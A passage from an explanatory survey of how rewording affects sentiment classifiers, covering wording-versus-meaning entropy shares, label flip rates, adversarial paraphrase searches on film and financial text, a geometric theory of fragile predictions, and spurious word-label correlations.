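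Higher scores mean easier text. Of the restaurant reviews from the beginning, "The food was great and we never had to wait" scores 104, and "I could not fault a single dish, and nobody kept us waiting" scores 82. The study's main text mentions eight target levels, but according to the appendix, only seven applied to sentiment because none of the original texts belonged in the hardest group. The seven levels ranged from 20 (very difficult, for university graduates) to 95 (very easy, for an eleven-year-old). The instructions specified a paraphrase at a given level but did not require the sentiment to stay the same.

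The two classifiers were RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The researchers used versions trained only on IMDb film reviews for the three review datasets, and versions trained on SST-2 and TweetEval for those two datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrases | Total information (nats) | Contribution of wording (nats) | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
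| IMDb | RoBERTa | 94.8% | 93.4% or 94.0% | 0.472 | 0.028 | 6.0% or 5.8% |
| IMDb | DistilBERT | 93.3% | 92.9% | 0.483 | 0.025 | 5.3% |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 94.3% | 93.9% | 0.472 | 0.027 | 5.8% |
| Yelp | DistilBERT | 92.9% | 92.6% | 0.518 | 0.030 | 5.8% |
| Amazon | RoBERTa | 91.0% | 89.5% | 0.361 | 0.036 | 10.0% |
| Amazon | DistilBERT | 91.2% | 90.3% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 8.5% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 87.4% | 82.5% | 0.210 | 0.039 | 18.6% |
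| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 89.0% | 84.7% | 0.274 | 0.045 | 16.5% |
| TweetEval | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 74.5% | 0.570 | 0.101 | 17.8% |
| TweetEval | DistilBERT | 77.7% | 75.3% | 0.592 | 0.086 | 14.5% |

IMDb has double entries because two tables in the study give different figures for the same model on the same data. The gap of 0.6 points hardly affects the wording share, but it makes the loss of accuracy either 0.8 or 1.4 points. The TweetEval texts come from the emotion task, which has four classes. That raises the maximum entropy to 1.386 nats, so the amounts of information for TweetEval are not comparable with those in the other rows.

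A wording share of about 6% can occur with different numbers of changed labels. Suppose half the IMDb reviews were positive and half negative. If the probability of every review's predicted class moved between 0.99 and 0.88, the wording share would be 6.0% of a total of 0.48 nats, and no labels would flip. If that probability stayed at 0.94 for 96% of the reviews, while the other 4% swung from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in the other, the share would be 5.8% of the same total, and 4% of the labels would flip. Both cases fit the published numbers about equally well.

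### Are short texts more sensitive?

Wang and colleagues suggest that text length explains the differences between datasets. The author of a long review can repeat an opinion many times, so if paraphrasing makes one sentence harder to classify, the classifier can still use the others. IMDb reviews average 226 words and SST-2 sentences average 20, and the wording share is about three times as high on SST-2. The tweets are even shorter and also have a high share.

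RoBERTa's wording share is higher on SST-2 (18.6%) than on IMDb (6%) mainly because the meaning of a short text contributes less to the prediction, and only partly because the classifier responds more to wording. Between IMDb and SST-2, the meaning term falls from 0.444 to 0.171 nats, while the wording term rises from 0.028 to 0.039 nats, or about 40%. If the total on SST-2 had been as large as on IMDb, the same wording term would have given a share of about 8%.

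The paraphrases of short texts may also be less faithful. Wang and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector meant to represent its meaning, and measured how widely the vectors spread. On each of the three review datasets, the spread among paraphrases of one text was 27% to 28% of the spread among different texts. On SST-2 it was 60%, and on TweetEval 54%. A paraphrase may have to replace a larger part of a short text, but if the vectors represent meaning even roughly, the paraphrases of a single sentence also differ more in meaning, and some of what the calculation attributes to wording on SST-2 is a change in content. This can't explain the higher share on Amazon, where the relative spread is the same as on IMDb.

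The same researchers also applied their method to multiple-choice reading tests, where length alone does not explain the results. They paraphrased the passage and measured how much of its influence on the chosen answer came from wording. With Llama-2, a language model from Meta that they had fine-tuned for the task, the share was 29.4% for stories of about 209 words and 16.2% for exam passages of about 683 words. The longer passages had a lower share, as expected, but even they had a higher share than film reviews a third as long. A reading question often depends on one detail that the passage gives once, whereas a reviewer's opinion is usually repeated throughout the review. Repetition is therefore probably what makes a prediction less dependent on wording, and length helps because longer reviews contain more repetition. Comparing long and short reviews from the same website would test this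 more directly than comparing datasets, which also differ in subject and in the source of their labels.

### Easier wording and the correct class

Wang and colleagues used the reading levels to check whether some kinds of wording are easier for a classifier than others. They first removed texts for which the output was close to a guess, since the order of two guesses means little. They then compared pairs of paraphrases of the same text and recorded whether the more readable one got the higher probability for the correct class. It tended to, and the tendency was stronger among pairs at least 25 or 50 points apart in reading ease. The same held for the reading tests.

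One possible reason is that customers seldom write reviews in the style of a graduate seminar, so a classifier trained on reviews was trained on little text of that kind. In that case the effect is an undesirable dependence on wording. A simple version may also state the opinion more openly. For an eleven-year-old, "I could not fault a single dish" might well be paraphrased as "All the food was good", which leaves less room for doubt and so justifies a higher probability. Readability scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because they depend only on the lengths of words and sentences.

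*When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) found an effect in the same direction. RoBERTa was consistently more accurate on language models' paraphrases of Yelp reviews than on the originals. According to the study, this is because the paraphrases drop reviewers' personal idioms and odd formatting and express sentiment in a shorter, more typical way. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that paraphrasing Yelp reviews slightly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues deliberately included paraphrases that are hard to read, although the two studies also used different versions of RoBERTa.

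### Does meaning dominate?

In the abstract of their preprint, Wang and colleagues conclude that meaning dominates, with more than 80% of the influence on every dataset. Their results support that figure, with a low of 81.4%. But the calculation treats everything that stays the same across a text's paraphrases as meaning, including words that the paraphrases share.

A classifier can respond to a single word and still have a wording share of zero. For example, a classifier might give a text a probability of 0.95 if it contains "great" and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the paraphraser always keeps "great" and never adds it, the output is the same for every paraphrase of a text, and the classifier appears to depend entirely on meaning. Real paraphrasers do sometimes replace "great", but they are unlikely to replace a film's title or its director's name. If a classifier had learned to associate a director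 with good reviews, the calculation would count that association as a response to meaning. It also counts consistent mistakes as responses to meaning, such as labeling an ironic complaint as praise in all seven versions.

Unfaithful paraphrases, by contrast, raise the wording share. If one version of a review is milder than another and the classifier's probability falls accordingly, the calculation counts this correct response as an effect of wording. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation. They assume that paraphrasing changes only the wording, but think it likely that it also changes the content to some extent, and that the wording term partly measures this change. However, only differences between the paraphrases have this effect. Ferrara and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini lowered taboo sentences by an average of 1.7 classes on their four-class scale. If a model softened all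 seven versions of an angry review equally, the wording share would hardly rise, but it would apply to milder reviews than the ones customers wrote.

The 6% applies to the wordings that ChatGPT 3.5 produced at seven reading levels, with each level weighted equally. People also vary their wording in ways that a reading level doesn't capture, such as slang, understatement and spelling mistakes, and a different paraphraser could give a different share for the same classifier and reviews. The 6% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much classifiers depend on wording in general.

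The mix of texts matters as much. In the first worked example, half the texts were like the one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If nine tenths were, the wording share would rise from 14% to 31%, even though the classifier would respond to each text as before. If all of them were, the share would be 100%. Meaning contributes less in a one-sided collection because the texts differ less in meaning. So a higher wording share on one dataset doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is more sensitive to wording there. For a fair comparison, the datasets would need the same proportions of positive and negative texts, and preferably the same proportion of hard ones.

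Even so, the low shares on long reviews are good evidence that the classifiers don't rely on style. Texts contain a great deal of information about wording that a classifier could in principle pick up. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) estimates how much by measuring how well a language model can predict each word of a story, with and without a context that fixes the meaning. For one clause of a story about a boy scout, 14.0 of 25.2 bits were wording and 11.2 were meaning. A sentiment classifier with two classes can output at most one bit, and on IMDb and Yelp very little of its output varies with sentence length, difficulty of vocabulary or the other things that change with reading level. The low shares are much weaker evidence that the classifiers don't rely on keywords, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers that saw only function words could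 still identify the sentiment.

### Related measures for language models

The sentiment results come from two encoders released in 2019. The reading tests provide limited evidence about larger models, because Wang and colleagues ran both RoBERTa and Llama-2 on them. RoBERTa's wording shares on the three test collections were 33.0%, 18.6% and 22.4%, and Llama-2's were 29.4%, 17.5% and 16.2%. Llama-2, the larger model, had the lower share on all three, but it is now several generations old.

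Later work has mostly applied the idea to language models that answer questions. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on the meaning of a question or only on the sequence of words that conveys it. They start from the same split of entropy, with the phrasing of the question as the thing that varies. Free-text answers can be partly alike, which entropy over separate classes ignores, so they replace entropy with the variance of vectors that represent the answers. Their prompt sensitivity ratio is

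$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}$$

where $U_e$ is the variance between paraphrases, $U_t$ is the total variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The constant has an odd side effect. A model that gives exactly the same answer every time has $U_e = U_t = 0$ and gets a ratio of 0.5, although it shows no sensitivity at all.

Cox and colleagues' ratio also has a different denominator from the wording share. They divide by the model's total uncertainty about one question, not by the information that texts give across a whole dataset. An entropy version of their ratio is 6% for each text in the first worked example. In the second, it is 71% for the two unstable texts and zero for the eighteen stable ones. A ratio for each text shows which texts are unstable, which an average over the dataset hides. Cox and colleagues also found that sampling answers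 across several phrasings of a question made the model's uncertainty a better guide to whether it was right, without reducing accuracy. A user of a sentiment classifier could do the same by averaging its probabilities over several rewordings of a review.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, had GPT-5-nano write five paraphrases of each question and computed the entropy of a model's five answers. On factual questions, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one 76% of the time for Gemma 3 27B and 71% for Llama 3 8B, where chance is 50%. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 33% and 52%, so disagreement between the five answers was no sign of an error. Taparia and colleagues conclude from results on smaller versions of Gemma that sensitivity to phrasing becomes a more prominent cause of failure as models grow. But they found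 only that disagreement predicts errors better in the larger models, which could be true even if disagreement became rarer. Their measures of different sources of uncertainty, as they point out, don't add up to a total, unlike the two terms in the decomposition for sentiment.

Other measures vary a different part of the input. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) deliberately changes the meaning of an ambiguous input by adding clarifications. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) rephrases the prompt in a classification task and defines sensitivity as the entropy of the predicted classes, scaled between 0 and 1. A prompted language model receives an instruction as well as the review, so the instruction's wording can also affect its predictions. A fine-tuned encoder receives only the review, so a fair comparison of wording shares would have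 to keep the language model's instruction fixed.

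## How often rewording changes the predicted label

A wording share of about 6% is compatible with no changed labels at all or with 4% of them changing, so anyone who uses only a classifier's labels needs to count the changes directly. If $f(x_i)$ is the predicted label for text $i$ and $f(x_i')$ is the label for its rewording, then over $n$ texts

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\big]$$

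Each term in the sum is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

### Average and worst case

When each text has several rewordings, the same predictions can give very different flip rates, depending on how flips are counted. Suppose a researcher rewords ten reviews five times each. Seven reviews keep their original label in all five versions, two get a different label in one version, and one gets a different label in four. Six of the 50 rewordings flip the label, which is 12%. But three of the ten reviews have at least one version that flips, which is 30%. If the researcher compares each original label with the majority label among its rewordings, one review in ten has changed, which is 10%.

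Researchers use all three counts. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines both the average over pairs and the share of questions with any change, for models that answer questions about medical images. If one in four paraphrases of a question changes the answer, that question counts as 25% in the first measure and 100% in the second. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses the majority vote and calls the result the mismatch rate.

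The 12% tells a company how often a label would change if a customer happened to phrase a review differently. The 30% is relevant if someone writes five versions and submits the one that misleads the classifier. This worst-case rate can only rise as the number of versions grows, so it means little unless the researcher also reports how many there were. If every rewording had an independent 3% chance of flipping the label, 25 rewordings would flip at least one label for

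$$1-(1-0.03)^{25} = 53\%$$

of the texts. In practice the rate rises more slowly, because the same unstable texts flip again and again.

### Flips and accuracy

Neither rate shows whether accuracy rose or fell, because a flip can correct a wrong label or make a right one wrong. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of corrections and the number of new errors. The table shows possible outcomes for 1,000 reviews, 850 of which the classifier labels correctly before rewording.

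| Wrong labels that become right | Right labels that become wrong | Flip rate | Accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 50 | 50 | 10% | 85% |
| 100 | 100 | 20% | 85% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 93% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 77% |

Accuracy does put limits on the flip rate. If there are two classes and rewording leaves the true class alone, the label flips only when exactly one of the two predictions is wrong. With accuracy $a$ before rewording and $a'$ after it,

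$$|a-a'| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; (1-a)+(1-a')$$

Wang and colleagues did not publish flip rates, but the accuracies they reported imply a range for them. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the average rewording flipped between about 1% and 12% of the labels. For single sentences from film reviews, the range is 5% to 30%. Both ranges are wide, so accuracy on reworded text is a poor substitute for counting flips.

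### Ordinary paraphrases of Yelp reviews

*When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, by Shresth Shroff, counts how often paraphrasing changes the predicted label. Two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-E4B, each paraphrased 5,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Shroff instructed the models to use different phrasing but keep the key points and the exact sentiment. He then classified the originals and the paraphrases with VADER, which uses a word list and rules, and with a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had fine-tuned on tweets.

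| Classifier | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy on Qwen paraphrases | Accuracy on Gemma paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa | 82.2% | 88.0% | 86.0% |

Rewording changed between 11.5% and 17.7% of the predicted labels across the four combinations. These are average rates for one rewording per review, since nobody selected the paraphrases to mislead a classifier. Although the rates are high, accuracy rose in three of the four combinations.

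Shroff attributes RoBERTa's improvement to its training on short, informal tweets, which the paraphrases resemble more closely than the reviews do. This explanation would also fit the results of Wang and colleagues, whose classifiers were trained on full-length film reviews and did not improve with paraphrasing.

Resemblance to the training text can't fully explain the improvement, because VADER has no training text and also improved on the Qwen paraphrases. Qwen may have replaced unusual expressions with common words of praise and complaint, which are more likely to be on VADER's word list. The extra "neutral" class in this version of RoBERTa could also matter. That label is always wrong for these reviews, so a paraphrase that states a mild opinion more plainly could change it to the correct one, whether or not the paraphrase looks like a tweet.

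The study's breakdown of the flips contains an error. For RoBERTa and the Qwen paraphrases, it reports 573 changed labels, of which 291 were improvements and 282 were losses. That would be a net gain of 9 reviews in 5,000, or 0.2 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 5.8 points, which is about 291 reviews. The 291 therefore seems to be the net gain, and the 282 is what remains after subtracting it from 573. If every change was either a correction or a new mistake, with $g$ corrections and $l$ new mistakes, then

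$$g + l = 573, \qquad g - l = 291$$

so there were 432 corrections and 141 new mistakes. Some labels may have changed from one wrong class to another, and in that case both numbers are lower.

In the corrected figures, at most 141 of the about 4,110 original reviews that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, or 3.4%, became wrong after rewording. Of the roughly 890 wrong labels, between 33% and 49% became right. A wrong label was therefore at least 14 times as likely to become right as a right one was to become wrong. This would be expected if most label changes involve reviews on which the classifier already had low confidence. Shroff found 700 original reviews for which the top probability was below 0.6, and RoBERTa labelled only 41.3% of them correctly.

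The corrections are still evidence that classifiers depend on wording. If a paraphrase means the same thing as the original and only the paraphrase gets the right label, the original wording caused the mistake. Shroff warns that testing a classifier on text that a language model has cleaned up or paraphrased will make it look more accurate than it is on text that people write themselves. As language models write more reviews, accuracy could rise even if the classifiers stay the same.

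### Searching for a wording that misleads

A low average flip rate doesn't rule out that many texts have some rewording that changes the label. To find out, researchers have to search. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used machine translation for this. Their program translated a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produced a list of candidate paraphrases. It scored each candidate $x'$ by how probable the translation system found it, relative to getting back the original sentence $x$:

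$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

The division matters because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, each one gets a smaller share of the probability. The program tried candidate rewordings until the label changed or the score fell below a threshold that the researchers had set using crowd workers' judgments. They used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, so whenever a faithful rewording changed the label, the new label was wrong.

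Ribeiro and colleagues compared the program with people on 100 sentences from film reviews. Three crowd workers per sentence each had ten attempts to reword it so that the label changed but the meaning didn't, and they saw immediately whether the label had changed. Other workers then judged whether the meaning had survived. People succeeded in 76 of the 300 comparisons and the program in 78. When people chose from the program's five best candidates, they succeeded in 99. The people and the program often succeeded on different sentences, so either search alone underestimates how many sentences can be reworded to change the label while keeping the meaning.

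The researchers also generalised the successful rewordings into replacement rules and applied each rule to the whole collection.

| Replacement | Share of correct labels that flipped | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "is" to "was" | 4% | "It was a really good show to watch" became negative |
| "movie" to "film" | 2% | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked" became positive |
| "film" to "movie" | 1% | "Excellent movie" became negative |
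| "this" to "that" | 1% | "Now that is a movie I really dislike" became positive |
| "the movie is" to "it is" | 1% | "It is terrible" became positive |

Few readers would say that these replacements change the reviewer's opinion. In the published examples, "film" shifts the predicted label towards positive and "movie" shifts it towards negative, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat the two words as weak signs of opposite opinions.

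Single rules flip few labels, but their effects add up. Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten rules each, and their rules flipped 3.3% of the correct labels on average. The rules they accepted from the program's suggestions flipped 10.9%, and reviewing the suggestions took them less than half as long as writing their own. An expert who tries a few rewordings by hand will therefore probably miss most of the rewordings that flip labels.

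These percentages are for an old and rather weak classifier, a fastText model that combines vectors for single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It mislabelled 22.1% of the test sentences before anyone reworded them.

### Financial sentiment

Sentiment classifiers for financial news are an obvious target for deliberate rewording, since a company gains if software gives its announcements a better label. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, points out that companies already adapt their language to software that reads their disclosures. The study used GPT-3 to reword sentences from Financial PhraseBank and tested whether this fooled methods that look for listed words. In the working-paper version, *Sentiment Spin* (2023), the attack succeeded on close to 99% of the negative sentences. Rewording can defeat these methods by replacing a listed word with an unlisted one, such as "loss" with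 "in the red".

The same working paper describes models such as BERT as robust, but *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Can Turetken, 2024) soon contradicted that conclusion. It tested an attack on FinBERT, a fine-tuned encoder for financial text, and FinGPT, a larger language model adapted to finance. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and this time the program chose among them according to the classifier being attacked. It favoured versions that a general-purpose model represents as nearly identical to the original but the classifier represents as different. The attack changed the predicted label for a substantial share of the sentences in three public datasets.

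A journal version followed in 2026, and a review by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, gives its figures. On Financial PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. The predicted label changed for 30% of sentences with FinBERT and 22% with FinGPT. Nearly all of these changes must have been new mistakes, because both models had labeled almost all the original sentences correctly. FinBERT's original accuracy was unusually high because it had been fine-tuned on this dataset. FinBERT's labels changed for 54% of a dataset of tweets and 50% of a dataset of headlines, and FinGPT's rates on both were in the low forties.

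According to an account of the working paper by klementoninvesting, *tripping up sentiment indicators*, rewording typically flips about 40% of FinGPT's labels and lowers its accuracy by about 20%. If the drop is 20 percentage points, at least a quarter of the flips did not turn a right label into a wrong one.

tommijohnsen describes three recurring types of error:

- **Falling losses.** A company that "narrowed its net loss" has good news for investors. When the rewording used "fell" or "dropped" instead of "narrowed", FinBERT changed its label from positive to negative, although a loss that falls is just as welcome as one that narrows.
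- **Comparisons without a directional verb.** If a sentence gives last year's profit first and then states that this year's "reached" a higher figure, the reader has to compare the numbers. Both models often missed the improvement.
- **Words with more than one use.** A forecast that sales will "fall between" two amounts only gives a range. FinBERT labelled such a sentence negative, apparently because of "fall".

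In each case the classifier reacts to a word that usually indicates the direction of the news and fails to combine it with the rest of the sentence. But the review's main example doesn't fit this explanation well. In the original sentence, operating profit "rose 10 percent" to 566 million euros from 515 million. The reworded sentence omits the percentage, which a reader can work out, and has profit that "increased" to 566 million euros, "up from" 515 million. A model could label this "neutral" instead of "positive" even though it contains two directional words.

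Rewording also affects the two models differently. FinGPT's labels mostly changed from positive to neutral, which happened to about 35% of its positive predictions on each of the two other datasets. FinBERT's labels more often changed from positive to negative. As tommijohnsen notes, the difference matters to a trader because a neutral label only removes a signal, while a negative one reverses it. An earlier version of the study, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (Can Türetken, 2024), measured the effect by mean absolute error, which reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If neighbouring classes are one unit apart, a reversal adds twice as much to this error as a move to neutral.

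tommijohnsen concludes that such failures are the dominant behaviour of these classifiers whenever the text differs modestly from what they were trained on. The experiment can't support that, because the search deliberately picked rewordings that the classifier was likely to misread. A journalist who phrases the same news differently isn't searching for them.

### How the rate depends on the search

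FinBERT's average and worst-case rates can be estimated from a related experiment. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) used the same attack to paraphrase 185 sentences from Financial PhraseBank that FinBERT had labelled correctly and whose labels all the annotators had agreed on. It then counted the sentences for which at least one of a limited number of randomly chosen paraphrases changed FinBERT's label.

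| Paraphrases per sentence | Sentences with at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 25 | 31% |
| all (median 35) | 39% |

The chance that a single paraphrase flips the label must lie between about 3% and 11%, because it is at least a quarter of the rate for four paraphrases and no higher than that rate. The worst case over all the paraphrases is therefore at least three and a half times the average. Going from 4 to 25 paraphrases raised the rate from 11% to 31%. If all sentences were equally unstable, it would have risen to 52%, which indicates that the flips are concentrated in certain sentences.

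In a separate calculation that covers only sentences with a flip, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari include 184 of the 185 sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the 39%. Possibly most sentences flip only for paraphrases that are less similar to the original than those used to calculate the 39%.

Using a different search, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher success rate of 93.4% against financial models such as FinBERT in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. When the rate is this high, people need to check the rewordings carefully, because the success rates of older programs fell sharply when Morris and colleagues enforced stricter limits on changes in meaning.

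A single faithful rewording that flips a label shows that the classifier can go wrong on that text, but a failed search shows only that none of the rewordings it tried flipped the label. If a search finds no flips in 300 randomly chosen texts, one can be 95% confident that the same search would find flips in at most 1% of similar texts, though a better search might find many more.

### When a small change in meaning is a large change for the classifier

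Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also developed a mathematical theory of why rewording changes the predicted label of some texts so easily. In the theory, a reference model turns each text into a vector and serves as the measure of meaning. The classifier computes its own vector for the text and chooses the label based on which side of a boundary that vector lies.

Near a given text, the theory treats a rewording as a small step $u$ that can combine several types of change, such as replacing a verb and moving a clause. For small steps, the squared distances that the two vectors move are approximately

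$$d_{\text{reference}}^2 \approx u^\top B u, \qquad d_{\text{classifier}}^2 \approx u^\top A u$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ record how strongly each type of change affects each model. The largest possible ratio between the two squared distances is

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0}\frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}$$

which mathematicians call the largest generalised eigenvalue of $A$ and $B$. If $\lambda^*$ is 9, some rewording moves the classifier's vector three times as far as it moves the reference model's.

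A large movement changes the label only if it goes towards the boundary. Let $\gamma$ be the distance from the classifier's vector to the boundary, and let $\eta$ be the largest change in meaning that still counts as a rewording. Let $\sigma$ be the distance that the vector can move towards the boundary per unit of change in meaning. According to the approximation, a rewording can flip the label if and only if

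$$\eta\,\sigma > \gamma$$

Suppose a text lies 0.6 units from the boundary. Replacing the verb moves the classifier's vector by 3 units for each unit of change in the reference model, and moving a clause shifts it by 0.2. If the verb's effect points straight at the boundary, $\sigma$ is 3, and the label can flip once the change in meaning exceeds 0.2. If the verb's effect runs parallel to the boundary and only the clause's effect points towards it, $\sigma$ is 0.2, and the label flips only if the change exceeds 3, which would be far too large for a rewording, although $\lambda^*$ is 9 in both cases.

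Rewording can therefore change a text's predicted label because the text lies close to the boundary, or because the classifier reacts strongly to a change that the reference model treats as minor. The switch from "narrowed" to "fell" looks like the second case. A confident prediction is less likely to change, but it still can if the classifier is sensitive enough to the words that were replaced.

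The researchers tested the theory on FinBERT, with a sentence-embedding model as the reference. For real paraphrases, the most disruptive combination of changes typically moved FinBERT's vector more than five times as far as any combination could move it towards the boundary ($\lambda^*$ was about 30 times as large as $\sigma^2$). Most of the disturbance inside the classifier therefore doesn't affect the label.

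The ratio $\gamma/\sigma$, the estimated smallest change in meaning that would flip the label, was good at identifying fragile sentences. When a sentence that flipped for a paraphrase within the median distance was paired with one that didn't, the one that flipped had the lower ratio in 91% of pairs. The ratio was much less useful for estimating flip rates. The approximation implied that about 97% of the sentences could flip, but the search found flips for only 39%. The gap is partly because the formula overestimates how far larger steps move the vector, and partly because the paraphrases covered few of the relevant directions.

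The theory also relies on the reference model to measure how much a rewording changes the meaning. Similarity scores can miss a change to the one word that carries the opinion. If the reference model misses such a change and the classifier responds to it correctly, the text still counts as fragile under the theory. The theory measures how much the two models differ on a rewording but cannot determine which of them is right.

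### Prompted language models

Large language models sometimes change their answers when multiple-choice questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on several paraphrases of each question. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, and only a minority of the models were consistent on nearly all of them. In sentiment classification, large language models may still change the predicted label less often than fine-tuned encoders, since they can follow a comparison of profits or recognise that a smaller loss is good news.

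These rates are not comparable with the 11.5% to 17.7% for Yelp reviews. They count a question if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, which gives a higher figure than testing one paraphrase per text. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers to reading questions also depended more on wording than the labels of long reviews did. Both differences could make language models look less stable than they would be on reviews.

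In the financial studies, FinGPT's predicted label changed less often than FinBERT's on all three datasets. This doesn't directly test tommijohnsen's distinction between models like FinBERT, which he or she says match patterns, and the strongest language models, which are said to read. FinGPT had been trained for financial tasks, so it isn't an example of a model that works from an instruction alone, and the search chose different rewordings for each model.

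GPT-4o had an even larger advantage in these experiments because it screened every candidate rewording and accepted only those it judged to keep the sentiment. Before the test, this screening removed any rewording that would have changed GPT-4o's label. GPT-4o would look almost perfectly stable on the rest, even if it changed its label as often as FinBERT on ordinary paraphrases.

It is still uncertain whether prompted language models change their sentiment labels less often when a text is reworded. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same texts and the same rewordings, chosen without reference to either model and checked by people. It would also need to run the original texts more than once, because a language model that samples its answers can give two different labels to the same review.

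## Which correlations between words and labels are spurious

Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, so a sentiment classifier makes fewer mistakes if it treats the word as a sign of praise. Few people would object to that, but many probably would if a restaurant-review classifier treated "pizza" as a sign of praise because the diners in its training data happened to like pizza. Researchers call the correlation between "pizza" and the positive label spurious, though they disagree about what makes it spurious. Under one influential definition, the correlation between "amazing" and the positive label is spurious too.

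In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phases of the moon, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter. Finding out whether a correlation is causal requires changing one variable and seeing whether the other changes.

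A correlation in the training data may have no effect on the classifier. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) therefore uses a separate term, "shortcut", for a spurious correlation that a model uses to make its decisions. Whether "amazing" is a spurious cue depends partly on how the term is defined, but only experiments can show whether a classifier relies on the word.

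### The argument that every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue from three premises:

1. The meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. Each word on its own says little about the meaning of the whole.
2. Competent speakers know this. They know that "amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, so they don't judge a review by the presence of that word alone.
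3. A dataset for testing whether a machine understands language should therefore give no advantage to a machine that judges by single words.

In such a dataset, each label should therefore be equally likely given any single word. With two labels, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and they count every departure from it as a spurious correlation.

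They accept that "amazing" is useful if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately. But they object that the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise, so a model that exploits it has learned reviewers' habits rather than how language expresses an opinion. The success of the 2015 word counter on Amazon reviews shows how well a model can do by exploiting such habits.

The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the third. A reader who would never judge a review by the word "amazing" alone may still treat the word as evidence. Most replies start from some version of this objection.

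### How a biased sample creates a correlation

Real datasets don't meet the condition, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of biased sampling to explain why. Someone draws texts from an unbiased source in which "amazing" occurs equally often with both labels. Whenever a text contains the word and is negative, the person rejects it with probability $r$ and draws another. Of the texts that contain the word, the person keeps all the positive ones and a share $1-r$ of the negative ones. The probability that a remaining text with the word is positive is therefore

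$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the person sees 1,000 texts with "amazing", 500 of each label. The person keeps all 500 positive texts and 100 of the negative ones, so 83% of the remaining texts are positive. That share would be 50% if $r$ were 0 and 100% if $r$ were 1.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody builds a dataset quite like this. They intend the model to approximate the result of many biases, such as instructions that prompt annotators to use certain phrases, or source texts in which people use a word mostly in one way.

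Collecting more texts from the same source doesn't remove the correlation. In a sample of $n$ texts that contain the word, the share of positive texts varies around $1/(2-r)$ with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r}}{(2-r)\sqrt{n}}$$

(The published formula for the variance contains an extra square.) For $r = 0.8$, the standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points with 100 texts and 0.37 points with 10,000. The larger sample makes the estimate of 83% more precise but does not move it closer to 50%.

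A larger sample also makes weaker biases detectable. If $r$ is only 0.1, the expected share is 52.6%. With 100 texts, that is about half a standard deviation from the 50% of an unbiased source, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 texts, it is more than five standard deviations away. Gardner and colleagues say that datasets deviate more and more from a competency problem as they grow, but in their model the deviation stays the same size and only the evidence for it becomes stronger. Adding annotators helps if their biases differ and cancel out, but not if they all share the same biases. Editing texts after collection can also help if the edits reverse the label about half the time.

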